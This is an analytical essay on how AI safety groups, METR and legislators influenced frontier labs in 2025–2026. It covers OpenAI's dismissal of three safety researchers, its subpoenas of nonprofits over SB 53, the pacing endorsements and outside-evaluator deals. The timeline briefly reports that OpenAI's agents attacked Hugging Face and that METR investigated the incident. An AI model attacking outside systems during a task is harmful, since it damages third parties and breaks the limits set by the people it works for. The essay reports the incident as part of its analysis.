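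The connection comes from Korbak. He said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which each gave an account of what had happened:

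- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies during an unprecedented investigation, while the company was still writing some of them.
- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and believed that senior people supported the work.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

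They also denied leaking information to the press about OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. Balesni thought OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

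The two sides may agree on more of the facts than they seem to. Korbak talked to METR, Balesni sent documents outside the company, and Wang opened the email. They dispute whether the rules were clear and whether the three broke them. Employers often have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in detail, but OpenAI could have published its policy on working with outside evaluators, which would have helped its case if the rules were as clear as it said. Until it does, neither account deserves full confidence.

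The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI didn't end the work, and METR was one of the four organisations it signed with in November. It gave those organisations narrower access than Altman had promised, though nothing public connects that to the dismissals. A more likely but less visible harm is that OpenAI's staff may be less willing to help evaluators now that the main contact for the last investigation has lost his job.

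### Allies in government, and a sheriff's deputy at the door

Safety groups achieved their firmest results through legislators. The sponsors of SB 53 had to give up its audits and most of its penalties, but companies that had only made promises now have to obey a law. Working through legislators also led to the most direct clash between a lab and the small groups that criticise it.

In 2025, while California was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin at his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. OpenAI wanted his private communications with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. It sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits in all, including the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company.

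OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Elon Musk was suing the company over the restructuring and that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project denied taking money from him.

Kwon gave a fair reason for asking Encode about Musk, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI also asked for documents about SB 53, which had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena that is a minor expense for a company of its size is a serious one for a group with a handful of staff. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute. SB 53 still became law, and both groups kept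 criticising OpenAI.

### The second half of 2026

If small organisations moved the labs at all, it should be visible in these months. The main events came in this order:

1. July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
2. 28 July: staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, with 1,134 signatures.
3. 12 August: METR staff begin studying Anthropic's research from inside the company.
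4. 26 August: METR publishes its investigation of the Hugging Face incident.
5. Shortly before 12 September: an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigns with a public warning about the threat AI poses to humanity.
6. 12 September: Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse pacing within nine hours of one another.
7. 15 October: Anthropic announces METR's employee-like access.
8. 16 November: OpenAI announces its four pilots.

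The employee letter came mostly from inside the labs. Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining the term "pacing", and she had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, pointed out that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, connected the letter to alarm over the Hugging Face incident. The incident probably won the letter signatures and attention, but Anthropic had already called on 4 June for the option of a slowdown, so some version of the letter might well have appeared without the incident.

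METR's investigation would not have happened, because there would have been nothing to investigate. OpenAI could also have published only its own report, but it needed somebody credible from outside, and METR had spent years becoming the obvious choice.

Very little is known about what the resignation changed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the endorsements came after it, but this shows little more than the order of events. OpenAI staff had also resigned with public warnings in 2024, and no chief executive endorsed a slowdown then. By September 2026 people were more willing to listen, so Coxon's warning may have mattered more, though as one of several pressures.

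Outside influence is clearest in the labs' decisions to admit outside evaluators. In November 2025, ten months before Amodei's essay, METR told its donors that it planned to work with AI companies on regular assessments of the risk of losing control of their systems. By the time Amodei made his commitment, METR had done much of this work, some of it inside Anthropic, and he named it as an example of the evaluators he meant. Anthropic would probably have given METR more access that autumn even without the essay. OpenAI was following a rival when Altman called Amodei's proposal a "great idea" and promised the same day to match it, but METR had helped to develop what that rival was offering.

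### Why did the labs' leaders change their minds?

Persuasion by safety groups can't by itself explain the timing of the September endorsements, because the groups had been making much the same argument since 2023 and the change took nine hours. Their arguments may have influenced the labs slowly, through staff who read them or who moved there from groups such as Apollo, where Balesni had been a founding member. But the leaders did not say that a safety group had convinced them.

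Amodei had cited both the speed of AI research and the Hugging Face attack. The attack would explain Altman's change of mind well, since it was his own company's failure. It would explain Anthropic's less well, because Anthropic had already raised the option of a slowdown in June. The attack probably made Anthropic's existing position acceptable to its rivals. The best evidence for this is that Musk endorsed Amodei's essay an hour after it came out, though he had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, according to Berkowitz.

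The timing is also consistent with fear of legislation. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence nine days earlier, the midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to stay in session and act on AI. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The labs had also learned in June that the government could take their models off the market without passing any law, so they might well prefer a regulator with written rules.

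This explanation has two problems. First, the Sanders bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and President Trump opposed regulation. Second, by November Amodei was asking for considerably more government power than Congress was close to imposing, which makes little sense as a way to avoid regulation unless he expected the incoming Democratic majorities to go further still. It is probably a better explanation of why the labs suddenly wanted to be seen agreeing than of what Anthropic wanted.

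Many critics preferred a commercial explanation. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported that Anthropic was about to file for a stock market listing at an expected valuation of $2 trillion. A slowdown negotiated by the leading labs could also freeze their lead. The investor Gavin Baker thought that Amodei was sincere but that his proposals would also help his business. Karpf agreed that the concern was genuine but argued that it came second to Anthropic's ambitions, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" and wanted the government to require tests that Anthropic already ran.

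That is a fair description of Anthropic's incentives, but it predicts the other companies' behaviour badly. Musk's company was behind, so it had the most to lose if pacing froze everyone's position. OpenAI had also just postponed its listing. Markets around the world dipped on the Monday after the endorsements. Posting an endorsement on X required no sacrifice, and none of the companies had yet given anything up, so their later steps are better evidence of motive. Mowshowitz noted that nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign its evaluator agreements in November.

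On balance, the incident and the speed of AI research best explain why the labs moved when they did. The political threat helps explain why they moved together and in public. Safety groups seem to have had more influence on what the labs agreed to do.

### Refused ideas as ready designs

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments rarely invent a policy when a crisis arrives. They usually adopt one that specialists have developed over many years, once a problem and a favourable political moment coincide. If labs work in a similar way, they could still adopt a proposal they refused in 2023.

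Several parts of the 2026 plans look like earlier proposals that the labs had turned down. Amodei's common limits resemble Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement, his outside evaluators resemble their mutual auditor, and his proposal to let the government block releases resembles PauseAI's approval agency.

Amodei cited bank supervision and aircraft certification as models, and anyone who wanted to regulate a dangerous industry might have thought of both without reading anything by a safety group. The case for METR's influence is stronger because it had more than a written proposal: it had staff who knew how to do the work, agreements it had already negotiated, and a year of practice. When Anthropic wanted an evaluator quickly, it could get both the design and the people from METR without paying for either.

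The same readiness has a drawback, because a lab that needs to act in a hurry will probably choose whichever available version of a proposal suits it best. The evaluators that labs admitted in 2026 had no power to stop a release.

### Weak proposals or weak proposers?

Perhaps the labs refused so many proposals because many were poor. Olson reports that critics see some of safety organisations' work as lacking in substance and too focused on how likely the world is to end. The 2023 letter's unclear scope, the vague Beijing red lines and the weakness of a fixed compute cap all support the critics. A richer organisation would have had the same trouble defending these ideas.

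The quality of a proposal doesn't predict the labs' responses very well. The safe harbour for researchers was specific and asked little of the labs, yet they adopted only part of it, and DeepMind never made the conditional promise that the London hunger strikers wanted. METR's idea of scaling safeguards to a model's abilities spread through most of the industry, despite its vague thresholds. It left each lab in charge of its own decisions, which PauseAI's proposal and the mutual auditor would not have done.

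Events in June 2026 came close to testing how labs respond to the same request from a weak proposer and a strong one. PauseAI had asked for a public authority that could keep a dangerous model off the market, and the labs ignored the request for two years. Then the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models. The order was much worse designed than PauseAI's proposal, because the department had published no danger threshold and set up no independent testing or appeal. Anthropic complied because the department could enforce the order.
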